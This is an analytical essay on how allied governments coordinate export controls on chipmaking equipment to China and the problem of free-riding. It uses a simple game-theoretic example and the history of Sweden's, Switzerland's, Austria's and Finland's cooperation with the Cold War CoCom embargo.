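# Coordinating Semiconductor Export Controls: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and the Problem of Allied Free-Riding

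## Chipmaking tools, the rules that control them, and free-riding

An export control is a rule that requires a firm to get a government licence before it sells certain goods, software, technology or services abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep China from buying the most advanced computer chips and many of the machines that make them. The US government cannot cut off the machines alone, because Dutch and Japanese firms make several of the most important ones, and South Korean firms run large chip factories, or fabs, inside China. The policy therefore works only to the extent that other governments restrict their own firms too, and American officials have spent years trying to get them to do so.

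The United States complains of free-riding, in which an ally enjoys the security that American restrictions provide while its own firms keep their sales or even take over orders that American firms had to refuse. Officials call taking over those orders backfilling. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, telling a congressional hearing, "We can't have a situation where other countries undermine US export controls by backfilling." The allies object that Washington claims power over non-American companies. *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson who told Politico that such measures were "unacceptable between partners." The Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis adds that it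 makes no sense to block European machines while some American firms may sell AI chips to China.

### Who makes the machines

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. Lithography machines print each layer's pattern with light. Other tools coat the wafer with light-sensitive chemicals, deposit thin films, etch material away, clean the surface and check for errors. Making a single chip takes over a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. For an October 2025 report, the committee collected sales data from the five largest toolmakers, which it estimates hold 80 to 85 per cent of the market. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, an industry ranking, puts the whole market at $136.2 billion that year and sales by ASML, the largest seller, at $27.5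 billion.

| Firm | Home | Main machines |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography, with about 83% of that market; the only maker of EUV machines |
| Nikon, Canon | Japan | Lithography, mostly for older kinds of chip |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating and developing, etching, deposition, cleaning |
| Applied Materials | United States | Most kinds except lithography and coating |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
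| KLA | United States | Inspection and process control |

What matters for the politics is where these lines of business overlap. Tokyo Electron sells against Lam and Applied Materials, so when an American firm has to turn down a Chinese order for an etching tool, a Japanese competitor may have something comparable in its catalogue. ASML has no American rival in lithography at all. If the Dutch government stops an ASML sale, no American firm can take it, and if it allows the sale, no American firm has lost it. (ASML depends on others in turn. The German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of lenses and mirrors.)

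In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describe the danger of free-riding from the American side. American firms were the dominant or only suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and process-control equipment, and nearly every Chinese fab relied on them. Dutch and Japanese firms had mostly stayed out of those niches because it would have cost billions in research to win a small and unprofitable share. An American ban could make that investment worthwhile by giving them the Chinese market without American competition. Allen and Benson thought that China alone would need decades to replace the American machines, but that with Dutch or Japanese help it might need "as little as a year or two". That estimate is a judgement with no calculation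 attached, but the mechanism is plausible. A firm that had paid for its research with sales in China could then compete with the Americans everywhere else.

### From light to AI chips to weapons

The industry labels each generation of chips by its "node", a figure in nanometres that falls as more transistors fit on a chip. Chips at smaller nodes use less power for the same computing, which is why AI processors use small nodes. American rules treat processors at 16/14 nanometres and below as advanced.

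Lithography largely determines how small a fab can make a chip's features, because light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. EUV machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light, have the shortest wavelength on the market. The previous generation, immersion DUV machines, sends deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a film of water, which sharpens the image. A fab can print finer lines with an immersion machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and ruins more chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that ASML's best immersion machines can make 5-nanometre chips, and that the older NXT:1980i can make 7-nanometre chips, with poorer results.

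How much a ban on EUV machines achieves without a ban on immersion machines depends on how poor a substitute the immersion machines are. SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 with DUV machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, at about 40 per cent against a usual 80. At half the usual yield, SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same number of good chips, and each wafer also needs extra exposures. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese firms cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. Immersion machines therefore give China a slow and expensive supply of AI chips, and EUV machines would make the chips cheaper and better. The same immersion machines also print 28-nanometre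 chips for cars and household electronics, of which China makes about two-thirds of the world's output, so a seller cannot tell from the machine which chips its buyer will make.

The US government's military argument for controlling chipmaking tools is based on the chips they produce. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, argues that advanced chips provide the computing power for AI. China could use that power to modernise its armed forces, improve the calculations behind weapons design and testing, and run mass surveillance. Because China could also make such chips itself, restricting chip sales is not enough without restricting chipmaking tools too.

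It is hard to dispute that advanced computing has military uses and that the Chinese military is seeking AI. Allen and Benson point out that the US government openly uses supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions and hypersonic flight, and the House Select Committee on the CCP cites a count of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The evidence linking a particular fab to a particular weapon is weaker. American officials infer that link from China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is supposed to serve the armed forces. A government less suspicious of that policy will see the same fab as a commercial chip plant.

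Fabs depend on toolmakers after the sale for repairs, software updates and engineers who keep production running and improve installed machines (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The House committee goes further and argues that a fab without this support cannot keep its existing lines competitive. Governments can therefore still limit the use of machines already sold by restricting their servicing. American law already stops Americans from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs without a licence, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would put similar limits on foreign engineers.

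### The American control tools

BIS can aim a control at a country, at a buyer or at a use. A countrywide control restricts sales of an item to anyone in the country. An entity control restricts sales to named buyers, most of whom appear on a register called the Entity List. An end-use control applies when the buyer will use the item for a particular purpose, such as making advanced chips.

The October 2022 rules put a countrywide control on eleven kinds of machine that are useful only for advanced chips. For the much longer list of "node-agnostic" tools, which serve old and new chips alike, BIS used an end-use control. CSIS explains that SMIC's 14-nanometre fabs could expect to be refused both types of tool, while its 28-nanometre fabs could still buy node-agnostic tools but none of the eleven restricted kinds.

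End-use controls allow ordinary chipmaking to continue, but they can be evaded. Under BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, the seller needs a licence when it has "knowledge" that the machine is going to a forbidden use. A buyer can get around that test by claiming to make 28-nanometre chips while planning to make 7-nanometre ones, or by moving the machine to another building after delivery. Controls on named buyers have a similar weakness, because a new company can take a listed company's place. The House committee therefore wants far more countrywide controls. The cost of countrywide controls falls on makers of chips for cars and washing machines, and on their suppliers.

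The effect of a licence requirement depends on the policy by which BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless there is a special reason to agree, which CSIS calls a ban in practice. "Case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" for 10 nanometres and below. One toolmaker then filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and the House committee found that BIS had approved 110 and denied 22, with the rest pending or returned. The approved machines were very likely for older chips. By contrast, when BIS (2023) listed a group of firms that develop advanced computing chips, it required a licence for every item under its jurisdiction and presumed denial for all of them. The policy can also depend on who owns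 a fab. In October 2022 BIS presumed denial for Chinese-owned fabs but promised case-by-case review for fabs in China that belonged to firms from trusted countries. Shortly afterwards the Commerce Department gave South Korean and Taiwanese firms one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment for their advanced fabs in China.

The controls described so far apply to American goods. The dispute with allies begins when American law also applies to machines that foreign firms build abroad. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out two ways this can happen.

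American export law can apply to a foreign-made item because of its American content. It does so if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of the item's value, called the de minimis threshold. The threshold is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for embargoed states such as Iran. A hypothetical Dutch machine worth $100 million could therefore go to China without American permission if it contained $20 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $30 million. For some chipmaking equipment BIS has set the threshold at zero, so any controlled American content is enough. One of these zero-threshold rules covers a class of immersion DUV machines bound for advanced fabs. An exporting country can exempt its firms from this rule by putting the machine on its own control list, as BIS notes Japan did in July 2023 and the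 Netherlands did in September 2024.

The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which can apply to an item with no American parts. It covers items made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* gives the example of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean firms that make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Because they make all their chips with American equipment, the US government claims the right to license the memory chips they ship to China.

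The rule is actually several rules, each limited to stated combinations of items, destinations and buyers. In December 2024 BIS added one for chipmaking equipment, which can cover a machine because it contains a chip from a plant that uses American technology. The House committee observes that virtually any complex tool contains such a chip. On paper, then, BIS can control nearly every advanced machine in the world, although it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from the countrywide version. Allies object to this as extraterritorial control. They hold that each state decides its own export restrictions, whether or not a particular restriction is wise.

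Countries usually agree such limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of goods its members license. It replaced CoCom, the West's Cold War committee on strategic exports. Its members decide by consensus, and they have no procedure for expelling Russia, which is one of them, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The list covered EUV but not immersion machines, and nothing could be added to it without Russia's consent. Russia vetoed several additions, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that by 2025 a growing number of states and the European Union had adopted the blocked controls on their own.

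### Free-riding, in numbers

That left bargaining between governments, and a small example with invented numbers shows why it is hard. Two countries, A and B, each earn 10 from selling machines to the same buyer. If both ban the sales, each gives up its 10 and gains security that it values at 14. If only A bans them, B's firms pick up a share *f* of A's lost sales, and the ban's security value falls to 14(1−*f*) for both countries because the buyer has replaced that share of the machines A stopped selling. A then has 14(1−*f*), while B has 10 from its own sales, 10*f* from new sales, and the same 14(1−*f*) in security.

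| | *f* = 0.8 | *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody bans | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| Both ban | A 14, B 14 | A 14, B 14 |
| Only A bans | A 2.8, B 20.8 | A 12.6, B 23.6 |

When B can replace most of what A stops selling (*f* = 0.8), A would get 2.8 by acting alone and 10 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. Both countries then get 10, although a joint ban would give each of them 14. When B can replace little (*f* = 0.1), A would get 12.6 by acting alone, so it does. A acts alone only when *f* is below 2/7, or about 0.29. Allen and Benson's account of 2022 fits this fairly well. In it, the United States was strong enough to act alone for a while, but had to bring in the other countries before their firms learned to make what American firms no longer sold.

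B does better by selling in both cases. Joining gives it 14, and staying out gives it 20.8 or 23.6. To bring B in, A has to offer a payment or threaten a penalty worth more than 6.8 in the first case and 9.6 in the second. The larger sum goes with the smaller backfill. Most of what B gains by staying out is the 10 it was already earning, which it keeps while A's sacrifice provides the security, so B can free-ride without backfilling, though backfilling makes the free-riding more visible.

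An extraterritorial rule removes B's gain from holding out if it lets A stop B's machines from reaching the buyer whether or not B agrees.

The table omits the option for B to keep selling its own machines and only forbid its firms to fill A's gap. With the same numbers, *f* is then zero and B has 10 + 14 = 24, its best result anywhere in the example. So it should be easy to get B to promise not to backfill, and hard to get it to give up its existing sales. According to CSIS, Washington asked the Dutch and the Japanese both not to backfill and not to export their own advanced lithography machines. The example overstates how well B does, because it treats B's own machines as harmless so long as A's are missing. That may be roughly right for etching tools, but it is wrong for lithography, since B's machines are the ones the buyer most needs.

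The example also leaves out the buyer's possible responses. The buyer can retaliate against a country that joins the ban, and it can build its own machines. If it builds its own, some backfilling happens inside China whatever A and B agree, and both lose the revenue that pays for their research. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers made more than a quarter of chipmaking-tool sales in China in 2026, up from under a tenth in 2021. The example also assumes that A bans its own sales of everything it asks B to ban, which Groothuis disputes.

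The largest omission is any difference in how much A and B value security. Many European governments do not share the American view of China. The Center for European Policy Analysis, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that Russia is Europe's primary security problem. CSIS found European allies wary of controls that openly target China because they think such controls would provoke Beijing and put trade at risk.

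Suppose B values a joint ban at 5 instead of 14. It would then prefer no ban, since 10 is more than 5, and with *f* at 0.8 it would take an inducement worth more than 14 to get B to join. This is not quite free-riding, because B is not avoiding its share of the cost of something it wants. The two situations look alike from Washington, because in both a Dutch or Japanese firm sells a machine that an American firm may not. One rough test is to offer B a choice between a ban that binds everyone, American firms included, and no ban at all. A free-rider should accept the ban, while a country that thinks the danger is exaggerated will refuse or ask to be paid.

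## Sweden and Switzerland in the Western embargo, 1949–1958

The United States ran into the problem of outside suppliers almost as soon as it began its Cold War embargo. It put strict controls on trade with the communist countries in 1948. At meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950, it agreed with the European members of NATO, except Iceland, to restrict exports jointly. The organisation they set up was secret at first and had no official name (Niklas Jensen-Eriksen, *No room for neutrality*, 2019). A Consultative Group set policy, and a Coordinating Committee beneath it did the regular work and gave the system its usual name, CoCom. Members made decisions unanimously and signed no treaty, and each wrote and enforced its own export rules. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, a Swedish economist who published the first full book on CoCom in 1968, called it a "gentlemen's agreement" but said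 it worked like a binding treaty.

The members kept three lists. They banned exports of the goods on List I, limited the quantities of those on List II, and watched the trade in those on List III in case they later wanted to restrict it. List I began with 144 items, mostly machine tools, oil and chemical equipment, precision electronics and certain metals, according to Jacqueline McGlade's chapter in Eloranta and Ojala's *East-West Trade and the Cold War* (2005). To keep goods from reaching the East through a third country, the importing country's government issued an import certificate, and the exporting country's government could then demand proof of delivery.

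CoCom members quarrelled over the control lists and sometimes profited from them. Japan joined in 1952, after Denmark, Belgium and France had pressed a reluctant United States to admit it, and soon sided with the Scandinavians against limits on shipbuilding. Japan also benefited from those limits, because restrictions on sales of heavy cargo ships, tankers and large fishing craft shifted demand towards the light vessels that its yards could build.

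Sweden and Switzerland were a bigger worry because they were not members of CoCom. Both had stayed out of the Second World War, had their factories intact, and could make many of the goods that CoCom members no longer sold to the East. They could also buy Western goods and pass them on. In the early 1950s, Czechoslovak officials tried hard to import through both countries what they could no longer buy directly. Even small sales by the neutrals could weaken the embargo, though their diplomats sometimes ridiculed the idea that such exports mattered to the Soviet economy. European members would not ban goods that the East could buy elsewhere, and under the unanimity rule any one of them could keep an item off the list. A Swedish firm that went on selling a product might therefore reopen the market to British, French and Italian makers too.

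Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom, saying that membership would compromise their neutrality. Swiss officials warned the Americans in 1949 that if word of their talks got out, the government would have to "deny flatly any intention" of cooperating. Washington therefore had to get the two countries to apply CoCom's controls without asking them to join.

### Sweden

Sweden began to follow parts of the embargo before anyone pressed it very hard. In 1949 it banned exports of strategic materials for atomic energy. That October Dag Hammarskjöld, then the senior official at the Foreign Ministry, told the British ambassador that his government had drawn on the British and French embargo lists for its new rules on arms exports. Bengt Nilson's *Undéns tredje väg* reconstructs these contacts from the ministry's files.

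Jensen-Eriksen dates a broader assurance to October 1950. The Swedes agreed to stop re-exporting Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union, and said that they sold their own "war materials" only to traditional customers, none of them behind the Iron Curtain. Nilson is more doubtful about what CoCom had been told by then. He found that the ministry never answered CoCom's approach that summer, and he suspects that the French delegates who reported Sweden's willingness to cooperate in October were thinking wishfully. Even as Jensen-Eriksen describes it, the assurance did not cover Swedish-made goods that were on the embargo list but were not weapons, the most important of which were ball bearings.

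The United States used Sweden's need for American supplies to press for more cooperation with the embargo. From April 1950 it withheld or delayed some export licences, and after the Korean War broke out in June, Swedish orders received lower priority. The most serious case for Sweden involved 20 long-range radar stations that it had ordered from the American firm Bendix in 1948 to watch its Baltic coast. The State Department blocked them when they were ready for delivery in April 1950, and later said that the US air force had requisitioned them for NATO allies. American officials were openly displeased with Swedish foreign policy. When Sweden's foreign minister, Östen Undén, raised the matter in New York that October, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, promised to look into it and strongly emphasised the need to keep sensitive goods from the Eastern bloc.

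Late in 1950 the Americans complained that UN troops in Korea had found Swedish bearings in a captured Soviet-made tank. SKF, the only Swedish maker, replied that they must have come from its former plant in eastern Germany, which it did not control. The Americans then changed their account and said the bearings were a standard model. SKF answered that they could then just as easily be American, since American firms had sold bearings to the Soviet Union before the embargo. The evidence against SKF was thin, but it made the company the main target of American pressure.

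On 5 January 1951 the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth, handed over CoCom's new lists and asked Sweden to apply them. The British and French ambassadors followed the next day. Sweden replied on 28 January that it kept to "normal trade". It sold arms only to traditional customers and would let other strategic exports grow only to them. Eastern Europe was not a traditional customer for either, so Sweden was in effect applying List II. In March Hammarskjöld agreed to share trade statistics as well, which met the requirements of List III.

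The remaining dispute was over List I. The Foreign Ministry calculated that the list covered 15 million kronor (about $3 million) of Sweden's exports to Eastern Europe, which had totalled 412 million in 1950. By its count, bearings made up 12 million of the 15 million, so the dispute was largely about one company's product.

Sweden was reluctant to give up even this much because its heavy industry depended on Polish coal, which it paid for partly with bearings. Alfred Zehnder (1951), who ran the political division of the Swiss foreign ministry, reported to his government on his talks with Hammarskjöld that March in *Rapport sur ma visite à Stockholm*. Zehnder learned that Sweden's stocks of Polish coal would last 15 days. Hammarskjöld planned to stall. He would argue that the "strategic balance" of the trade favoured the West, because Swedish imports took raw materials away from Soviet war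 production, and he would ask the Americans to move some bearings off the embargo list. Zehnder warned him against negotiating at all. He said the Swiss had learned from the wartime blockade that the other side was satisfied only if they accepted almost all its demands.

The Swedes also hoped that private firms would refuse Eastern orders on their own, so that the government would not need to ban them. Zehnder thought this a little frivolous, but SKF did roughly that. About a quarter of its exports went to Eastern Europe, and it estimated that 90 per cent of those were embargoed types. Niklas Stenlås and Mikael Nilsson, in another chapter of Eloranta and Ojala, write that SKF remembered its treatment in the Second World War and wanted to avoid a blacklisting at any cost. It offered to give up the embargoed sales except where it already had orders. In the spring of 1951 it agreed with American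 officials to sign no new Eastern contracts for militarily important bearings, but it could go on selling standard ones if the quantity did not rise. CoCom governments were still considering an embargo on bearings, so a firm from a neutral country had restricted its sales before its competitors in NATO countries. According to Stenlås and Nilsson, the Foreign Ministry thought SKF had gone too far, and the ministry and SKF then both argued that the same rules should apply to every Western maker.

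Butterworth and Hammarskjöld reached a general understanding on 15 June 1951. In five secret points, the Swedish government promised to do its utmost, in future trade agreements with the Eastern bloc, to avoid licensing exports of embargoed goods. It could still license them when necessary to protect "essential Swedish import interests", but it had to inform the American government first. In return, the Americans accepted what they called a "moral obligation" to have their embassy work to remove the difficulties that Swedish buyers met in Washington. The Americans had already delivered part of their side of the exchange in May, when the State Department licensed the 20 radar stations, which were on a Swedish ship three days later. Acheson attached no conditions to the licence, but Sweden's ambassador in Washington had written home in April that the radar might be released if the two sides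 reached a real understanding on Eastern trade.

The government told exporters to refuse embargoed orders without giving the real reason. They were to say that they lacked capacity or raw materials.

A dispute with Poland tested the understanding within months. In trade talks that opened in October 1951, the Poles asked for 15 million kronor of bearings and much more iron ore in exchange for coal. Hammarskjöld thought Sweden had to offer more bearings and, as agreed, informed Butterworth. Butterworth threatened reprisals against SKF's subsidiaries in the United States and a cut in British coal deliveries, then flew to London for support. The Swedish ambassador there told the British that if Sweden could not offer bearings, it might have to send Poland ore that would otherwise go to Britain. Britain needed the ore for rearmament and refused to help the Americans. Washington then proposed to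 ship a million tons of American coal to Sweden, but Swedish ports could not unload enough ocean-going ships, Sweden was short of dollars, and Britain would not give up any of the American coal it was importing. On 9 November the State Department gave way and let SKF export as many bearings as Sweden needed to secure its fuel for 1952.

The exception stayed in place because Washington could not replace the coal, though it could punish Sweden for selling bearings. Sweden then used the exception sparingly. The final agreement gave Poland 10 million kronor of bearings, of which only 3 million was in embargoed types. Because prices had risen, the quantity was no larger than the year before. Sweden's next agreement with East Germany included no strategic goods, and its agreement with the Soviet Union left the value of bearings unchanged.

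The American embassy was pleased, and reported in December 1951 that Sweden had adopted a policy "equivalent to that of NATO countries" and that this was its furthest departure from neutrality so far. American supplies came more slowly than the Swedes had hoped. Through the summer of 1951 their diplomats tried and failed to get Sweden treated as a high-priority buyer. In November officials in Washington told them that the United States would judge applications case by case and that American forces and allies came first. The US government did not decide until February 1952 that Sweden could buy American military equipment, and the two governments exchanged notes to that effect in the summer.

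### Switzerland

In the spring of 1951, the Special Committee on East–West Trade, an American interagency body, pointed out in *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland* that the American government could not threaten Switzerland with the loss of aid, because Switzerland received none. It added that trade with the Soviet bloc was only about 6 per cent of the Swiss total and falling. Sweden had received loans and some conditional grants, but was not planning to ask for more. The committee advised against cutting off assistance to either country over its Eastern trade.

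Klaus Ammann's chapter in Eloranta and Ojala explains why the Swiss defended their trade with the East even though it was small. They believed neutrality required them to trade with both sides. Heinrich Homberger, the dominant figure in the main Swiss business federation, thought the Eastern markets might matter again. The trade also funded compensation for Swiss owners whose property communist governments had nationalised, and the compensation would stop if the trade did. Under a 1949 agreement, Poland owed 53.5 million francs, which it paid by letting the Swiss withhold 3 per cent of the money due for most of its goods and 6 to 18 per cent of the money due for its coal.

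Homberger responded to American pressure by capping Switzerland's strategic exports at a "normal" level, *courant normal*, which in practice meant the level of 1949–50. Switzerland would keep its existing customers but not take the orders that CoCom members had to refuse. Such a promise not to backfill is the concession that costs an outside country least. Britain and France found the Swiss measures satisfactory, but the United States did not and asked Switzerland to cut its existing sales.

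The Swiss government had also acted against re-exports. It introduced controls on certain goods in transit in December 1950, and import certificates, which barred the holder from re-exporting the goods, in January 1951. Washington nevertheless stopped licensing List I goods for Switzerland, except in some pending cases where it had definite information that the Swiss were not exporting or re-exporting goods of the same type. In April it blocked 40 Swiss purchases. In June the Swiss government reintroduced controls on strategic exports and invited an American delegation to Bern, partly to avoid appearing to act only under American pressure.

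Harold Linder, the State Department official who headed the delegation, reported on the talks in telegrams that the American envoy sent home. According to the first, *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State* (Patterson, 1951), the Swiss began by stressing that they did not want to profit from other countries' restraint. They proposed annual quotas for new orders at the 1949–50 level, about $5 million, and wanted to complete existing contracts as well. Linder's team calculated that deliveries under old contracts would come to about $6 million in 1951, so exports that year could reach nearly twice the "normal" level, which was itself well above the 1947–48 average of about $3 million. The quotas also included $1 million of goods that Switzerland did not produce, such as nickel and diamonds, and could only have re-exported.

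The Swiss figures also left out the older part of List I, covering only the 102 items that the three big Western powers had added. The Swiss called this a misunderstanding. Linder accepted that it might be, but found such a lack of thoroughness "inconsistent with Swiss character". Patterson's telegram of 4 July, sent under the same title, describes the next meeting. The Swiss argued that the exports were unimportant, that old contracts paid for goods they had already imported, and that neutrality required normal trade. Linder said his objective was "no quota". The Swiss replied that an embargo was "impossible" for a country in their position, and Linder reminded them of American casualties in Korea. Homberger then asked what would happen to Swiss firms' pending applications for American export licences. Linder said he could not recommend that his government grant them under the circumstances.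 He left convinced that American firmness had shaken the Swiss and that a practical solution was possible.

On 23 July 1951 Linder and Jean Hotz, director of the Swiss government's commerce division, reached an unwritten compromise. The Swiss lowered their List I exports from the normal level to an "essential" one (*courant essentiel*), and Linder accepted that they could export such goods in justified cases. The Swiss restrictions were still somewhat looser than those of CoCom members.

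The new List I quota was 8.4 million francs, or about $2 million. The Swiss had first asked for $5 million a year on a shorter list, so on paper they gave up more than half, although the two figures may not treat old contracts in the same way. In practice they gave up less, because the following year firms used only 4.2 million francs of the List I quota and 9.7 million of a 65 million quota for List II. Swiss firms were losing interest in Eastern customers, who wanted machines but offered little that Switzerland wanted, while Western Europe was booming. Jensen-Eriksen counts machinery as the only export branch that suffered under the agreement, but Ammann attributes its decline to the difficulty of trading with planned economies and to better opportunities elsewhere.

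### Austria and Finland

Austria and Finland could not have bargained as the Swedes and the Swiss did. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955 and could interfere with its export controls. Finland bordered the Soviet Union, owed it large war reparations until 1952, and sold a fifth to a quarter of its exports to the communist countries. CoCom therefore treated both as countries through which strategic goods might reach the Soviet bloc. CoCom members could sell them what they needed for ordinary peacetime use but almost no munitions, and the members regularly reported their strategic sales to the CoCom secretariat. American screening committees in Vienna and Helsinki checked shipments from the United States.

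Western governments did not want to press too hard, because a strict embargo could have damaged both economies, strengthened the local communists and pushed the countries towards the Soviet bloc. Britain also wanted to keep its large trade with Finland.

Austrian and Finnish officials helped with the screening. By 1948, American and Austrian authorities had set up a joint system to stop strategic sales to the East. Finland made no agreement with the Americans, even an unofficial one, but its officials and industrialists worked closely with the American diplomats in charge of export controls. By early 1950, the Americans could tell CoCom that they had found "no evidence of diversions" of the strategic goods they had sold to Finland. Adler-Karlsson, who had no access to confidential files, concluded that Finland's relationship with Moscow made any cooperation with CoCom "unthinkable", but files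 opened since then have proved him wrong.

Firms in Finland needed official permission to export to the Soviet Union, and the Bank of Finland handled every payment. Jensen-Eriksen (2019), in *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*, describes how this system, which existed to manage trade quotas and the balance of payments, could also stop embargoed Western goods without anyone having to mention CoCom. The Finns had a commercial reason to use it this way, because they paid for Western components in hard currency while the Soviet Union paid them in roubles they could not convert.

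Finland's cooperation did not extend to its own products. Its government refused to stop selling tankers and copper to the Soviet Union, although both were on CoCom's lists, and Washington tolerated the refusal. Austria became much less useful to CoCom in December 1955, when it liberalised its foreign trade and so stopped closely monitoring what crossed its borders.

### Why the neutrals complied

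Historians agree that Sweden and Switzerland cooperated with the embargo largely because they depended on American supplies. In the standard study of the Hotz-Linder agreement, André Schaller defends the agreement as compatible with neutrality but accepts that the Swiss gave way because failure to reach one would have had serious consequences for their supplies. The two countries also depended on the West for arms. Marco Wyss argues that by insisting on armed neutrality and refusing to buy weapons from the East, the Swiss became more dependent on Western weapons and so put their neutrality at risk. Sweden's radar stations are a similar case.

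Jensen-Eriksen thinks that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain cooperation with the embargo, because many people in the neutral countries also saw the Soviet Union as a threat. A British official suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". Finnish industrialists paid for anti-communist campaigns at home and used their cooperation to show that they belonged to the West. Among businesses, conviction is hard to separate from prudence. SKF assured the Americans that it was on the Western side, but it was also terrified of their blacklist. A Swedish official who met engineering exporters in 1951 noted that they wanted only a copy of the American lists, because they expected the Americans to pursue anyone who sold listed goods, whatever Washington told the Swedish government.

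The order of events gives some indication of why the two neutrals cooperated. Sweden restricted atomic materials and arms in 1949, before the United States began withholding licences. On their valuable exports, bearings and Swiss machines, the neutrals made their largest concessions only after the United States had stopped issuing licences. Shared fear of the Soviet Union probably made the early steps easy and helps to explain why the agreements held with so little inspection, but it was not enough to make either country give up sales it valued.

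Secrecy and exceptions lowered the price of agreeing. The historian Birgit Karlsson observes that the Americans cared about the content of Swedish policy and the Swedes about its form, so each could have what it wanted most. The Swedish government could say truthfully that it had joined nothing and signed no treaty on the embargo, while the Americans got most of what membership would have given them. (The understanding of 2023 with Japan and the Netherlands also went unpublished.)

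Because the neutrals were outside CoCom, they had to keep proving to the Americans that they could be trusted. Each also negotiated with Washington alone, whereas small CoCom members could combine to block an American proposal. Sweden made extensive concessions, while Denmark, a CoCom member, kept a fairly independent trade policy. The Poles called the Swedes "more Catholic than the Pope" after failing to buy bearings in Sweden and then getting them from NATO countries.

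Whether this was compatible with neutrality is still disputed. The former diplomat Sverker Åström and Undén's biographer Yngve Möller argue that Sweden made limited concessions within a consistent policy of neutrality. Paul Cole and Wilhelm Agrell see the same concessions as steps towards a hidden alliance with the United States. Nilson takes a position between them, arguing that Sweden could formally claim full independence but in practice met the American demands. In the Swiss case, Ammann rejects Schaller's defence and doubts that any country can be economically neutral. International law did not oblige a neutral state to trade equally with both sides in a conflict that was not legally a war, so the disagreement is mostly about what the two countries had led others to expect of them.

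The neutrals kept a good deal of ordinary trade with communist Europe. They supplied about half of all non-communist exports to the region during the Korean War, and still close to 40 per cent at the end of the decade. American exports to the communist countries fell from $350 million in 1949 to almost nothing by 1956, according to McGlade. American exporters could reasonably complain that others were trading where they could not. However, the neutrals' share was large partly because everyone else's sales had collapsed, and the United States had chosen to restrict far more than the strategic goods it asked the neutrals to withhold.

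### The list cuts of 1954 and 1958

By then CoCom's own members were unhappy with the lists. American officials had pushed the lists to more than 450 items, including Chinese hog bristles and the plastic Bakelite, and Britain and Denmark complained of the cost to their industries. The members made the first large cuts in 1954 and more in 1958. Harold Stassen (1954), who ran the American aid agency, told Congress in May 1954 that a sound policy should be judged less by the volume of trade than by the kinds of goods traded and the terms. He also admitted that a lack of public knowledge had hampered the programme, much of which was secret.

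The cuts helped Finland most. CoCom took many of the goods that Finland sold to the Soviet Union off the lists, so by the end of the 1950s Finnish exports no longer substantially undermined the embargo, even though Finland had not changed its policy.

In September 1954 the Swiss government ended the Hotz-Linder agreement, but it kept restricting trade, too strictly in the Soviet view. Whenever CoCom changed its quotas, the Swiss adjusted theirs, explaining that they did not want to profit at the expense of countries under restriction. The relaxation did little to revive Swiss trade with the East, which was 3.5 per cent of total Swiss trade in 1954 and 3.4 per cent in 1958. This fits Ammann's view that the embargo was not the main obstacle to that trade.

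Friction over re-exports continued in 1960 and 1961, when American officials complained to CoCom that buyers were diverting goods sent to Sweden to the Eastern bloc. They also approached many Swedish companies to stop them from selling embargoed American electronics there. CoCom had kept high technology on its lists through every round of cuts and added new products as Western firms developed them. Finland was selling electronics and telecommunications equipment to the Soviet Union by the early 1980s, when Washington again sought agreements with countries outside CoCom.

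## Disputes and side agreements over technology sales in the 1980s

By the end of the 1970s the United States could no longer use aid to press its allies on export controls. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in the 1979 study for Congress *Technology and East-West Trade*, reports that American aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion in 1949, when trade between Western and Eastern Europe was worth $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Washington had never carried out the threat in its Battle Act to stop aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the East. European and Japanese officials still found CoCom useful.

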